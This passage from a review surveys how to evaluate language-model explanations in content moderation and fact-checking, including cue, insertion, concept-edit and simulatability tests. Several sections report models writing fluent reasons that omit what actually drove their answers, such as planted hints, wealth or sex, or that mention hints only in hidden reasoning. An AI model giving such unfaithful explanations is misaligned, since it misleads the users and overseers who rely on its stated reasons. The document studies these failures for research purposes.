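To mark an implied statement wrong, a grader needs some idea of the right one, and that is less settled than the error counts suggest. One post in the English sample claims that "good girls don't get raped". The model wrote that the post implied women have control over whether they get raped. Muti and colleagues counted this as an error because it seemed to support the post's message, but another grader might have marked it correct because it reasonably describes what the post assumes.

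Muti and colleagues measured how closely people match one another on this task, a figure missing from the 2020 study. For 75 of the Italian comments, they compared assumptions written by students with those of an expert. The BERTScore was 0.685 and the BLEU score was 43.7 out of 100, both far from perfect. Llama's assumptions for the Italian comments scored lower against the human answers, at 0.570 and 26.1.

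Disagreement about reasons is easier to count when people give their reasons as highlighted words. *Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used this approach. In its English dataset of about 20,000 posts, three annotators labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal, and marked the words that supported their choice. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.42 for the labels and 0.49 for the highlights. Both figures were higher in a Portuguese dataset, where two experts chose between only two labels, but agreement rose more for the labels, to 0.75, than for the highlights, to 0.62.

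One of their examples attacks people who favour "illegal immigration and islamic culture refugees", calling them idiot liberal progressives and globalists. The three annotators gave these answers:

| Annotator | Label | Words marked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | hate speech | illegal, immigration, islamic, liberal, progressives, globalists |
| 2 | offensive | immigration, islamic, culture, refugees, idiot, liberal, progressives, globalists |
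| 3 | hate speech | illegal, immigration, islamic, progressives, globalists |

The usual way to build a single correct answer is to take the majority label and keep the words that at least two people marked. Here that gives "hate speech" and the six words annotator 1 marked. A model that reproduced annotator 1's highlight would get a perfect F1. A model that reproduced annotator 2's would get about 0.71, even though a competent human gave that highlight, because only five of its eight words are among the six correct ones (precision 5/8, recall 5/6). Only annotator 2 marked "idiot", which may be why they labeled the post offensive rather than hate speech. The majority vote removes both that word and their label.

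The choice of measure can change which model looks better. Muscato and colleagues trained one version of a classifier on majority answers and another on the full spread of answers. The first version was slightly more accurate at predicting the majority answer (69.6% vs. 68.7%), but the second scored higher on a measure that rewards matching the spread (70.2% vs. 64.4%). They used a single random seed, so the one-point gap means little, but the six-point gap is less likely to be due to chance.

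People can also disagree when they rate finished highlights instead of comparing them with a reference. Muscato and colleagues asked five people to rate how much sense a model's highlights made, on a scale from 1 to 5. For a sarcastic post about girls joining the Boy Scouts, two people gave 4 and the others gave 3, 2 and 1. The same people also rated faithfulness by judging whether the highlighted words had probably influenced the model, though if Jacovi and Goldberg are right, they could only guess at that.

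Free text introduces a further bias, because only annotators who saw some possible offence in a post wrote implied statements for the 2020 corpus. For the ironic post about all-female casts, a model might answer that the author is making fun of the prejudice. An annotator who read the post that way would have written no implied statement, so the model's answer would match nothing in the reference set.

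### Reasons that change the reader's verdict

A reader who is unsure whether a post is hateful may rely on the model's reason to decide. Huang, Kwak and An (2023), in *Is ChatGPT better than Human Annotators?*, gave ChatGPT 795 implicitly hateful tweets from *Latent Hatred* and asked whether each was hateful, requesting a yes or no and a one-sentence explanation. They asked about each tweet three times and combined the answers. ChatGPT recognised 636 tweets, or 80%, as hateful. The test included no harmless tweets, so it could not detect false alarms like those Zhou and colleagues found.

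On a sample of 100 tweets, crowd workers rated ChatGPT's explanations as clearer than the human ones (5.39 against 4.68 out of 7), but their ratings for informativeness did not differ significantly. The format favored ChatGPT, which wrote a whole sentence about the post, while the human answers gave only the implied statement, such as "non-white people are enemies". A worker could easily find such a statement unclear as an explanation even if it was the right implication.

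For the 159 tweets that ChatGPT did not call hateful, three workers each voted hateful (+1), not hateful (−1) or unsure (0). The average vote was −0.41 when they saw only the tweet, −0.52 when they also saw ChatGPT's explanation, and +0.29 with the human-written statement. The text shown with the tweets therefore changed whether workers, on average, judged them hateful.

Huang and colleagues interpret the +0.29 as a sign that the human statements were less convincing, because it is closer to zero. This is a strange reading, since the human statements moved the average by 0.70 and ChatGPT's explanations moved it by 0.11. They also report that the smaller change is highly significant, with a t statistic of −13.75, which looks too large. Each tweet's score is an average of three votes and can only move in steps of a third, so scores over 159 tweets vary too much for a change of 0.11 to be that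 significant. The t statistic would fit the gap between the human statements and ChatGPT's explanations much better. The evidence that ChatGPT's explanations reinforced people's existing opinions is therefore weaker than it seems, but there is strong evidence that a stated implication can reverse those opinions.

Wang, Hee and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating GPT-3 Generated Explanations for Hateful Content Moderation*, tested both directions deliberately. They chose 100 tweets, 25 for each possible number of "hateful" votes from three earlier annotators. They then prompted GPT-3 to explain why each tweet was hateful and, separately, why it was not, whichever was true. Across three rounds, 2,400 people in the United States rated the tweets, with or without explanations, and judged the explanations they saw. These are the average ratings for persuasiveness, out of 5, with the plainest prompt:

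| Majority view of the tweet | Explanation of why it is hateful | Explanation of why it is not hateful |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful | 3.60 | 2.33 |
| Not hateful | 3.37 | 3.03 |

Readers were fairly good at rejecting excuses for hateful tweets. For harmless tweets, however, they found false accusations of hatefulness more persuasive than correct defences. A second prompt, which told GPT-3 to reason step by step, nearly closed this gap, but the accusations still scored slightly higher, at 3.27 against 3.21. A convincing accusation may be easier to write because the writer can point to a hateful implication, while a defence has to argue that there is none.

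In one tweet, a user told the reader to ban the Nazis before worrying about the user's own tweets. Three people who saw the tweet without an explanation rated its hatefulness 2, 2 and 4 out of 5. GPT-3's explanation for why it was hateful was that it downplays the severity of Nazi ideology, which is almost the opposite of what the tweet means. Even so, two of the three people who read that explanation rated the tweet 4. Those who read an explanation for why it was not hateful rated it 2, 1 and 1.

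Wang and colleagues found that the explanations could lead people to misclassify roughly 20% of the tweets, in either direction, compared with judgements made without explanations. This figure doesn't estimate how often a real moderation tool would mislead people, because the experiment produced an explanation for the wrong verdict on every tweet, while a tool would do so only when its own label was wrong. Showing the two opposing explanations together reduced the problem.

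### Right and wrong explanations in fact-checking

Fact-checking allows a cleaner test because the claims have known answers. For *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 crowd workers to judge 20 claims each as true or false. Half the claims were true, and all came from a collection whose writers had tried to fool readers. Some workers saw only the claim. Others also saw ten passages retrieved from Wikipedia, or an explanation that ChatGPT had written from those passages. ChatGPT's verdict was right for 78% of the claims.

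Overall, people with explanations were right 74% of the time and people with passages 73%, against 59% for those with neither. Explanations were much quicker to use, at about one minute per claim instead of two and a half. The averages conceal what happened when ChatGPT was wrong. These error rates follow from the accuracies that Si and colleagues report:

| What participants saw | Errors where ChatGPT was right | Errors where ChatGPT was wrong |
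|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 39% | 51% |
| Claim and Wikipedia passages | 21% | 46% |
| Claim and ChatGPT's explanation | 13% | 65% |

People made a third as many errors with a correct explanation as they did without help, but did worse than chance with a wrong one. They spent about as long on claims with wrong explanations as on those with correct ones, so they do not seem to have noticed a difference. When asked how they had decided, many said that the explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted the passages, or that they knew nothing about the topic and trusted ChatGPT.

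When ChatGPT was right, readers made 8 fewer errors per hundred claims with explanations than with passages. When it was wrong, they made 19 more. At these rates, explanations lead to fewer errors overall if the model is right more than about 70% of the time (19 / (8 + 19)). ChatGPT in 2023 was only slightly above that threshold, which is why the two overall accuracies are so close. If the model were right 95% of the time and people behaved the same way, they would make errors on about 16% of claims with explanations and about 22% with passages. This is an argument for using explanations from stronger models, but people might also check a more reliable model less often, and its remaining mistakes could be harder to spot.

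The experiment's design makes it hard to tell whether the reasons themselves misled people, because ChatGPT's explanations included its verdict, while participants given passages saw no verdict. Some people may have copied the verdict and ignored the reasoning. To separate the two effects, the experiment would have needed a group that saw only "true" or "false".

Si and colleagues tested two ways to reduce people's reliance on wrong explanations. They showed some participants ChatGPT's best arguments for and against the claim side by side, and gave others the passages together with the ordinary explanation. Both reduced that reliance, but neither made people more accurate than the passages alone did. Some of the for-and-against arguments were plainly bad. ChatGPT's argument against the claim that Neptune has more than 13 moons was that it has 14, "contradicting the claim", when having 14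 moons would support it.

*Show me the evidence* (Warren, 2026) examined what people do when looking at the evidence is optional. Non-experts judged claims together with an AI system's verdicts, and could easily open the evidence behind them. The experiment varied the kind of explanation, the system's certainty and whether its advice was correct. People used the evidence in every condition. They opened it less often when they had a plain-language explanation, but turned to it when the explanation seemed insufficient or flawed. They also tried to work out how reliable the sources were, although the experiment deliberately hid the sources.

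These results are more encouraging than those of Si and colleagues, but compatible with them. Checking an explanation when it seems flawed protects people from clumsy mistakes, but much less from wrong explanations that read well, which were the kind that misled participants in 2023. Warren concludes that explanations are valuable when combined with evidence.

The study is also chapter 7 of Sun's (2026) doctoral thesis at the University of Copenhagen, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*. Sun distinguishes an explanation's utility, meaning whether it helps people do what they want to do, from its plausibility and its faithfulness. The 2023 figures illustrate this distinction, since readers found ChatGPT's right and wrong explanations similarly plausible, but the right ones helped them and the wrong ones did harm.

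Moderators' situation differs slightly from fact-checkers' because their main evidence is the post itself, which they already have. They can't look up in an encyclopedia whether it implies that women are less qualified. They can look for context, such as the rest of the conversation or the speaker's identity, but an explanation that already supplies a plausible implication may make them less inclined to do so.

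### The duty to give reasons

In the European Union, platforms must give users reasons whether or not moderators find them useful. Article 17 of the 2022 Digital Services Act requires a hosting service that removes a user's post as illegal or against its terms to send that user a statement of reasons. The service must also do this when it suspends an account or applies a lesser restriction, such as making a post less visible. There are some exceptions, such as for high-volume deceptive commercial content.

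In the statement, the platform must set out the facts and circumstances it relied on. Where relevant, it must disclose whether someone reported the post and whether it used automated means to detect the post or decide what to do about it. It must identify the law or contractual term at issue and explain why the post breaks it. The statement must also include how to contest the decision and be specific enough for the user to do so effectively.

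A language model could help explain why a post breaks a rule. If the platform's terms forbid demeaning women, a user needs a sentence like "It implies that women are less qualified" rather than "your post violated our policy on hateful content". For that purpose, the sentence has to be a good reason, and the user can reread the post and dispute it. The facts and circumstances of the decision are a separate matter, because they concern what the platform did.

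Suppose a classifier removes the example post about hiring standards, and a separate language model then writes the notice. The language model's prompt contains the post, the rule and the verdict. Unless the prompt also includes information about the classifier, the language model has no basis for saying why the classifier reached that verdict. It can still write a fluent reason, as GPT-3 did for whichever verdict Wang and colleagues asked it to defend.

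Ordinary records can provide some of what the user needs, such as whether a person reviewed the post or another user reported it. The cause of the classifier's decision is harder to provide. If the crude rule about "hire" and "women" had removed the post, the user might appeal by disputing an implication that played no part in the decision, and could win without anyone discovering the rule.

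## Experiments that change the input

A moderator could uncover the crude rule about "hire" and "women" by editing the post. If the classifier accepts "we are delighted to hire more engineers" but removes "we are delighted to hire more women", the word "women" caused the removal, whatever reason the user received. As Parcalabescu and Frank explain, this is the common way to test a stated reason, because researchers usually don't know how a model reached its prediction. They change something in the input, then check whether the label changes and whether the stated reason mentions the edit.

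| | Rationale mentions the change | Rationale leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
| Label moves | The reason includes a real influence | The reason omits a real influence |
| Label stays | The reason may claim an influence that did not exist | No sign of unfaithfulness |

Most tests count cases in the top right cell. Sampling can also change the label, so Herrewijnen and colleagues warn against treating a single run as definitive. Researchers can run both versions of the input many times, or read the label probabilities if the model's owner makes them available.

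### Planted cues

An influence is easiest to check for when the experimenter has planted it. Turpin and colleagues (2023) added biasing cues to prompts. In the version that Mayne and colleagues describe, a typical cue is a remark that a Stanford professor favours a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer and its explanation doesn't mention the professor, the explanation counts as unfaithful. As Young (2026) summarises the result in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, models rarely mentioned the cues, even when the cues changed their answers.

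Turpin and colleagues also designed a social-bias task, which Matton and colleagues describe in *Walk the Talk?*. Each question asks the model to choose between two people without enough information to decide. In one, a rich man and a low-income man are helping with a library bake sale, and the model is asked which of them is generally incompetent. Turpin and colleagues added weak evidence to such questions, in this case that the low-income man asks for help with the measurements while the rich man checks the oven. A model that picks the low-income man out of prejudice can then cite the measurements as its reason. Turpin and colleagues found that models could write explanations that masked social bias. This matters more for ordinary use than the professor's remark, because the influence comes from what the model has learned rather than from a hint that users would seldom write.

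*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) used planted hints to test reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before a separate answer. Young reports that one of these models, DeepSeek-R1, acknowledged the hints 39% of the time, but applies this figure to hints in general in one place and only to sycophantic hints, which appeal to somebody's opinion, in another.

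How often a model acknowledges a hint also depends on whether the researcher reads its chain of thought or its answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) covers 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint influenced one of 12 open-weight reasoning models, which anyone can download. In 55.4% of these cases, the model acknowledged the hint in its chain of thought but not in its answer, and in 11.8% it acknowledged the hint in neither. In an extreme case from *Lie to Me* (2026), GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged hints in 93.0% of its chains of thought and in none of its answers. The paper calls this suppression, but the answers might omit the hint only because they omit most of the reasoning.

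### What counts as a mention

Young tested how much these rates depend on the scoring. The data came from 12 open-weight reasoning models and 498 exam questions, each paired with five kinds of hint towards a wrong answer. Young used three methods to check for acknowledgement of the hint in the 10,276 traces where the model had changed its answer to the hinted one. A list of 38 text patterns, such as "the professor suggested", found an acknowledgement in 74.4%. Having three language models vote on the traces that the patterns had missed raised this to 82.6%. Claude Sonnet 4, asked whether the hint had served as a reason for the answer, found an acknowledgement in 69.7%, 12.9 points below the second method.

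| Traces | Patterns plus three judges | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 82.6% | 69.7% |
| With sycophantic hints | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| From DeepSeek-R1 | 94.8% | 74.8% |
| From Qwen3.5-27B | 98.9% (1st of 12) | 68.3% (7th) |
| From OLMo-3.1-32B | 71.9% (9th) | 81.0% (3rd) |

(The figures for patterns alone are less certain. Young's breakdown of them by kind of hint averages to about 82%, not 74.4%.)

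The disagreement was largest for sycophantic hints. In 883 of those 2,034 traces, the patterns and judges found an acknowledgement and Claude Sonnet 4 did not, while the reverse happened twice. A trace can mention a hint but misdescribe its role, for example by noting that the professor suggested B and then arguing for B as if the suggestion had played no part. The question Claude Sonnet 4 answered is closer to what faithfulness means but harder to answer reliably, and Young does not claim that any of the three methods is correct. The 39% from Chen and colleagues and the 94.8% here are therefore weak evidence of whether DeepSeek-R1 became more faithful, particularly as the prompts and model versions also differed.

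Researchers also dispute what an omitted hint proves. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. In one example, a model is asked whether you can transport a coin along a sea of mercury. Without a hint, the model reasoned that the coin would probably sink, and answered no. With a professor's hint, it reasoned that the flowing mercury would pull the coin along, and answered yes. The new steps may well have produced the new answer, but the chain of thought leaves out why the model took them. Failing a cue test therefore shows that the model omitted an influence, not that its stated steps had no effect on the answer. A model that passes by admitting it followed the professor may still leave out other influences, such as the wealth of the two men at the bake sale.

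### Models that ignore the cues

The test also needs cases in which the cue changes the answer. Mayne and colleagues call the loss of such cases the vanishing signal problem. They report that Claude Opus 4 showed signs of reliably ignoring the usual cues, and that Anthropic retired the measure for Claude Sonnet 4.5. They quote the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, Anthropic's report on testing that model, in which the company said it did "not currently have viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness".

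The share of explanations that mention a cue is calculated from the answers the cue changed, so it is less reliable when the cue changes few answers. If a cue changes 200 answers in 1,000, one more mention raises the share by half a percentage point. If it changes five, one more mention raises the share by 20 points. Those five cases would also be unusual, since a cue is most likely to sway a model that was nearly undecided. A model that ignores a professor's wrong answer is behaving well, but this doesn't show that it would report an influence that did change its answer, such as the dialect of a post. The same is true of a model whose developer has trained it to resist familiar cues. Mayne and colleagues responded to this problem by scoring explanations on whether they help an observer predict the model's behaviour.

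Hints still changed roughly a third of the answers when Young tested 12 open-weight models in early 2026, using 498 questions and five hints (29,880 combinations). Cue tests can therefore still expose unfaithful reasons in models like these, even if they reveal little about models that resist the cues.

### Inserted words

Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023), in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, searched for influences on a model's prediction instead of choosing one in advance. They trained a small language model to insert a few words into an input so that a second model would change its prediction. If the second model's new explanation mentioned none of the inserted words, they counted it as unfaithful.

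In one example, the input describes a man in a black suit playing an instrument with his symphony. The model labelled the statement "A tall person in a suit" neutral. When the editor inserted "blue" before "suit", the model changed its label to contradiction, which is sensible because the man's suit is black. But its explanation was "A man is not a tall person", which doesn't mention the colour.

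The researchers tested four model designs on e-SNLI and two sets of commonsense questions, using both the editor and randomly chosen adjectives and adverbs. They found an insertion that changed the label for 57% to 67% of inputs. They found an insertion that changed the label and wasn't mentioned in the explanation for up to 37% of inputs in e-SNLI, and up to 59% and 52% in the other two datasets. No design was consistently the most faithful, although earlier work had hoped the reason-first designs would be.

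These percentages do not estimate how many of a model's ordinary explanations are unfaithful. The editor tried only four candidates at each of four positions, and more attempts could have found more failures. Atanasova and colleagues stress that the test is incomplete because it checks only the reasons for the changed prediction. Matton and colleagues similarly object that an explanation for the edited input may not reflect how faithful the model is on the original one.

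Atanasova and colleagues also built new inputs out of the explanations. A model labelled one pair of sentences neutral and explained, "Just because people are talking does not mean they are having a chat." The researchers then gave it the pair "People are talking" and "They are having a chat." If the stated reason was enough for the label, the model should have answered neutral again, but it said that the first sentence entailed the second. In e-SNLI, the researchers could build such a pair for about 40% to 45% of inputs, and the model's new answer contradicted the original label for between 17% and 24% of these pairs.

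### Why repeating every word passes

Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024) noticed in *The Probabilities Also Matter* that a model could get a perfect score on the inserted-word test by copying its whole input into every explanation. The explanations would always mention the inserted word, but a reader would learn nothing about which words mattered.

Take an invented classifier that gives "we will hire more women this year" a 0.1 probability of being offensive. An experimenter inserts one word at a time, for instance "lazy" before "women" or "grudgingly" before "hire". One model writes selective rationales and another copies the post, but both assign these probabilities:

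| Inserted word | New probability of "offensive" | Shift | Label moves? | Selective rationale mentions it | Copied post mentions it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| lazy | 0.9 | 0.8 | yes | yes | yes |
| grudgingly | 0.7 | 0.6 | yes | yes | yes |
| quickly | 0.2 | 0.1 | no | no | yes |
| local | 0.2 | 0.1 | no | no | yes |

Only "lazy" and "grudgingly" change the label, and both models mention them, so both score 0% unfaithful. Siegel and colleagues instead measure whether mentions become more common as the influence grows. For each insertion i, let M_i be 1 if the explanation mentions the word and 0 if not, and let I_i be the total shift in the label probabilities,

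I = ½ · Σ_y |P(y) − Q(y)|,

where P and Q are the probabilities before and after the insertion. With two labels, this equals the change in the probability of either one. The score is the correlation

r = Σ(I_i − Ī)(M_i − M̄) / √(Σ(I_i − Ī)² · Σ(M_i − M̄)²),

where Ī and M̄ are averages. For the selective rationales, Ī is 0.4 and M̄ is 0.5. The top of the fraction comes to 0.6 and the bottom to √(0.38 × 1), or about 0.62, so r is about 0.97. For the copied posts, M never varies, so both top and bottom are zero and the correlation is undefined. A model that copied the post but dropped words at random would average about zero.

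Measuring the size of the shift also avoids a smaller problem with counting label changes. An insertion that raises a probability from 49% to 51% changes the label, while one that raises it from 1% to 49% does not, even though its effect is far larger.

Siegel and colleagues found something close to the copying problem in real explanations from Meta's Llama 2 models. On ECQA, a set of commonsense questions, the 70-billion-parameter model's explanations left out 24.1% of the insertions that changed its answer, compared with 29.3% on e-SNLI. By the older test, the ECQA explanations were more faithful, but the correlation was only 0.08 on ECQA, compared with 0.41 on e-SNLI. The ECQA explanations were long and repeated much of the question, so they mentioned inserted words whether or not those words affected the answer.

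Reasons can be bad even when the correlation is high. In one e-SNLI example, the researchers inserted "joyous" into a description of four horses pulling a carriage. The model switched from neutral to contradiction for the statement that the horses were scrawny, and explained, "The horses are joyous, so they are not scrawny." This rightly counts in favour of faithfulness, because the explanation mentions the word that changed the prediction, but the inference is wrong, since a joyous horse can be scrawny.

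In a follow-up, *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025) proved that a model can get a perfect score on the inserted-word test even when its mentions are statistically independent of influence, whereas on the correlation test it would then score at most zero. They also identified a weakness in the correlation test, their own measure. Suppose a model mentions 80% of the insertions that change its label and 20% of those that don't. If half of all insertions change the label, the correlation between mentions and label changes is 0.60. If only 5% do, the correlation falls to 0.31, even though the model's mention rates are the same. This matters because random insertions rarely change a prediction.

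Their alternative treats the rationale as a classifier that separates the insertions that mattered from those that didn't. They ask the same model for concise and for comprehensive explanations, plot the share of influential words it mentions against the share of irrelevant ones, and measure the area under the curve. The area is 0.5 if mentions are unrelated to influence and 1 if they separate the words perfectly. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) has the same problem of few changed labels with models that read images as well as text. One of its scores is 1 minus the share of all examples that are failures. If only 2 predictions in 100 change, that score cannot fall below 0.98, however bad the explanations are, so the paper also reports how often explanations mention the change to the input when the prediction changes.

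Siegel and colleagues tested 75 models and found that larger and more capable ones gave more faithful explanations on every measure they used. Mayne and colleagues, by contrast, found that very weak models explain themselves poorly but that size made little consistent difference beyond a modest level of ability. They also cite two earlier studies that found mixed and negative trends.

One example from the 2025 study is hard to interpret. The input describes an older man sweeping the ground and another person entering a building, and the model has to judge whether the older man is outdoors. Inserting "greyish" before "building" changed the model's prediction from 99.8% neutral to 93.8% entailment. Its new explanation was that sweeping the ground implies being outdoors. Siegel and colleagues call this explanation unfaithful because it doesn't indicate that "greyish" had such a large effect.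 But the word may have made the model give more weight to the sweeping. Atanasova and colleagues had raised this possibility about their own test and assumed it was rare. In that case, the explanation would be incomplete but not made up. A complete one would have to say that the building's colour helped show where the man was, which no human annotator would write.

### Changing a whole concept

Matton and colleagues change whole concepts, such as a person's sex or wealth, because inserting adjectives is a poor way to find out whether a model relies on them. They asked GPT-3.5 which of two candidates was better qualified as a nurse, a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman, each with some good qualities. It chose the woman in 74% of 100 runs. Its explanations often cited skills, traits and age, but never sex. When the researchers swapped the sexes but changed nothing else, it chose the woman,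 now the 54-year-old, 70% of the time. One explanation favoured the younger woman for her problem-solving skills, and another, after the swap, favoured the older woman for her experience.

To do this systematically, they had GPT-4o list the concepts in a question and write versions with one concept removed or replaced. They collected 50 answers to each version. The effect of concept C on the answer to question x is

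CE(x, C) = average over edits x′ of D_KL(P(Y | x′) ‖ P(Y | x)),

where P(Y | x) gives the probability of each answer. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, D_KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P · log(P / Q), is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. The researchers compare this effect with EE, the share of explanations which imply that the concept influenced the answer. The faithfulness score is the correlation between CE and EE across concepts. Because a question may contain only three concepts, they pooled information from similar concepts in other questions to steady the estimates.

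The bake-sale question gave these results:

| Concept | GPT-3.5: effect | GPT-3.5: cited | GPT-4o: effect | GPT-4o: cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What each man was doing | 0.37 | 100% | 0.03 | 100% |
| What they had signed up for | 0.04 | 2% | 0.03 | 0% |
| Wealth | 0.28 | 2% | 0.64 | 0% |

GPT-4o scored −0.34. It always cited the men's tasks, which hardly affected its answer, and never cited their wealth, which affected it most. GPT-3.5 scored 0.72, but it almost never cited wealth either, even though wealth affected its answer nearly as much as the tasks did. A model can therefore have a good average score and still leave out something in a way that a user would consider serious.

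The edits also showed what kind of influence the explanations left out. When the question mentioned the men's wealth, the models almost always answered that nobody could tell who was incompetent, and both GPT models cited the ambiguity of the situation. When the researchers removed the wealth details, both GPT models often chose the man who had asked for help, though the situation was no less ambiguous. Matton and colleagues infer that mentioning social status triggered safety training, which teaches models to avoid potentially harmful answers. When they swapped the men's wealth so that the man asking for help was rich, GPT-3.5 became more than twice as likely to choose him, a bias that runs against the usual stereotype.

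Across 30 social-bias questions, GPT-3.5 scored 0.75, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.62 and GPT-4o 0.56. The 90% intervals are wide (0.42 to 1.00 for GPT-3.5 and 0.24 to 0.86 for GPT-4o), so the order is uncertain. Scores on 30 medical exam questions were lower, between 0.30 and 0.50. One of these questions was about long-term treatment for a young woman with signs of an eating disorder. Claude's explanations never mentioned her mental status on arrival, which affected its answer more than any other concept. They almost always mentioned her vital signs and her refusal of treatment, which affected its answer much less.

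These experiments are closer to ordinary use than those that plant a hint, but they rely on edits that change only what they are meant to change. Matton and colleagues report that GPT-4o sometimes made mistakes when writing the edits, and that the method can fail when two concepts are correlated. For example, if a patient's age also suggests her likely illnesses, removing her age may barely change the prediction, because the model can infer her age from the other details.

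### Changes the model names itself

A researcher can also ask the model to name an influence on its prediction, then test the answer. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, asked models to list the words that, if removed, would make the label impossible to determine. They replaced those words with a redaction marker and asked for the label again in a new session, with "unknown" as an allowed answer. If the model still chose a label, the list failed the test. In a variant, the model redacted the text itself. They also asked models for small edits that would reverse the label, such as changing a biology degree on a résumé to a computer science degree to get a "yes" for a programming job.

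The results varied by model, task and type of explanation. Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters named the necessary words well in two of four tasks, including a simple puzzle in which only a person and a place matter. Its edits reliably reversed the label only for film reviews. Mistral, with 7 billion parameters, was much better than the others at naming the important words in reviews. All these models are old, so the results are better evidence about the method than about current systems.

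A model can fail the redaction test because its list of important words is incomplete, even if the words it listed did influence its prediction. A film review may contain "excellent", "loved" and "masterpiece", each enough to make it positive. If the model lists only "excellent", it fails the test because it can still recognise the review as positive without that word. Madsen and colleagues add that another prompt might have produced a better explanation, so failures do not show that a model cannot explain itself. They still take failures seriously, since ordinary users won't try six prompts.

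A model could pass such a test by redacting an entire paragraph, though Madsen and colleagues did not see this happen. It could also pass by imitating people, without any knowledge of itself. If it labels reviews as people do and edits them as people would, the edits will usually reverse its labels.

*LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) applies a stricter test, which also checks whether such an edit is much larger than it needs to be to reverse the label. Suppose a model predicts heart disease for a man with a blood pressure of 135, and its explanation is that it would have predicted low risk at 110. If it would also have predicted low risk at 130, the explanation is true but a poor guide to where its prediction changes.

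To find the smallest edit that would change a model's answer, the researchers used questions with only two to four features, such as a house's floor area and its numbers of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors. They asked each model about every possible combination of values, up to 1,936 per dataset, which showed exactly where its answer changed. Then they asked the model to revise each case so that it would give the opposite answer, and checked the revision in a new session.

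When researchers asked models to revise an input so that their prediction would change, the revision nearly always worked but was usually far too large. OpenAI's o3 succeeded every time, but when it had to make a house worth more than $1.5 million, in 46% of cases it chose the largest house allowed, with 10,000 square feet and the maximum number of every kind of room. Almost any model would call that house expensive, so we learn nothing about o3 in particular from the edit. When the researchers asked for the smallest edit that would work, models usually changed too little. In the income dataset, the average success rate across seven models fell from 97% to 36%. Even with this instruction, models found a smallest possible edit only 15% of the time on average.

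Across 50 rewordings of the income question, 91.4% of one Llama model's failed edits still failed under every wording, so unstable predictions do not explain the failures. More capable models and models given more time to reason did not do clearly better. A failed edit is stronger evidence of unreliability than a missing word in a rationale, because the model made a definite, false claim about its own behaviour.

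Other studies are more favourable, partly because their tests are less demanding. Mayne and colleagues cite earlier work, including Randl and colleagues (2025), which found that models' edits typically reversed their predictions but did not test whether the edits were the smallest possible. *Evaluating the Reliability of Self-Explanations in Large Language Models* (2024) likewise found that edits could be faithful and similar to the original text, but recommended checking each one. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) reports that larger models were much better at reversing their own predictions (a correlation of 0.87 between size and success) while keeping the edited text close in meaning to the original. Staying close in meaning is a looser requirement than finding the smallest edit that changes the answer, so this result doesn't show that larger models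 have learned where their decisions change. The larger models' edits also overlapped more with human rationales, which makes them more plausible but could simply reflect better imitation.

Checking an edit takes one more run of the model, so a moderator could do it routinely. Suppose a model's explanation is that it would have accepted the post about hiring standards if "women" had been "engineers". If it still labels the edited post offensive, the explanation was wrong. If it accepts the edited post, "women" mattered, but the model could have been responding to the implication that women are less qualified or following the crude rule about two words. To find out which, the moderator needs an edit that keeps both words and removes the implication, such as "we are delighted to hire more women".

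## Tests of whether a reason predicts the model's behaviour

When a model says it removed a post because "it implies that women are less qualified", a moderator will expect it to accept "we are delighted to hire more women", which doesn't imply that. If the model removes that post too, her prediction was wrong and the reason misleading. Researchers measure this by asking an observer, either a person or another model, to predict a model's answers with and without its reasons. The observer's accuracy is called simulatability, and a reason scores well if it raises that accuracy. Researchers don't have to decide whether a sentence "mentions" a cue or an inserted word, which is where Young's scoring methods disagreed.

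### Reasons that give away the label

In the simplest version, the observer reads the rationale for a post and predicts the model's label for that same post. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* that a rationale can make this easy by revealing the label. "This is offensive because it calls women less qualified" states the label, and "it calls women less qualified" comes close. An observer who reads either will correctly predict "offensive", even if the model was only reacting to the words "hire" and "women".

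Hase and colleagues call this leakage, which is hard to avoid because a good reason for a label usually points to that label. They trained a small language model, T5, to act as the observer. It could identify the answer from human-written explanations alone about 85% of the time for a set of commonsense questions and about 97% of the time for e-SNLI.

To control for leakage, they sorted examples into two groups, according to whether the observer could work out the label from the explanation alone. For each group they calculated the gain G, which is the observer's accuracy with the input and the explanation minus its accuracy with the input only. The leakage-adjusted score is the plain average of the two gains, whatever the sizes of the groups:

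LAS = ½ · (G_leaking + G_not leaking)

Suppose 900 of 1,000 rationales reveal the label and the other 100 don't. From the posts alone, the observer gets 80% of labels right in both groups. With the rationales, its accuracy rises to 100% in the first group and falls to 70% in the second. Overall accuracy rises from 80% to 97%, a gain of 17 points, but the adjusted score gives the two groups equal weight and is only (20 − 10) / 2 = 5 points.

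This correction is incomplete because the observer can still succeed in the leaking group by copying the label, and each such success counts as a gain. The formula mainly stops a model from improving its score by giving away labels more often. It also gives rare cases a lot of weight, since about 3% of the human explanations in e-SNLI determine half of their score.

Even so, the adjustment changed which explanations looked useful. For the commonsense questions, one of the models chose an answer and then explained it, much like the label-first model of Camburu and colleagues. The observer predicted 92.3% of this model's answers when given its explanations, and 90.1% of human answers when given human explanations. After the adjustment, the human explanations scored 14.7 points and the model's scored −1.3, which is indistinguishable from zero. The best of the four model designs, which wrote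 an explanation for every possible answer before choosing one, scored 10.3. BLEU, the word-overlap measure that Sap and colleagues relied on, did not correlate with these scores.

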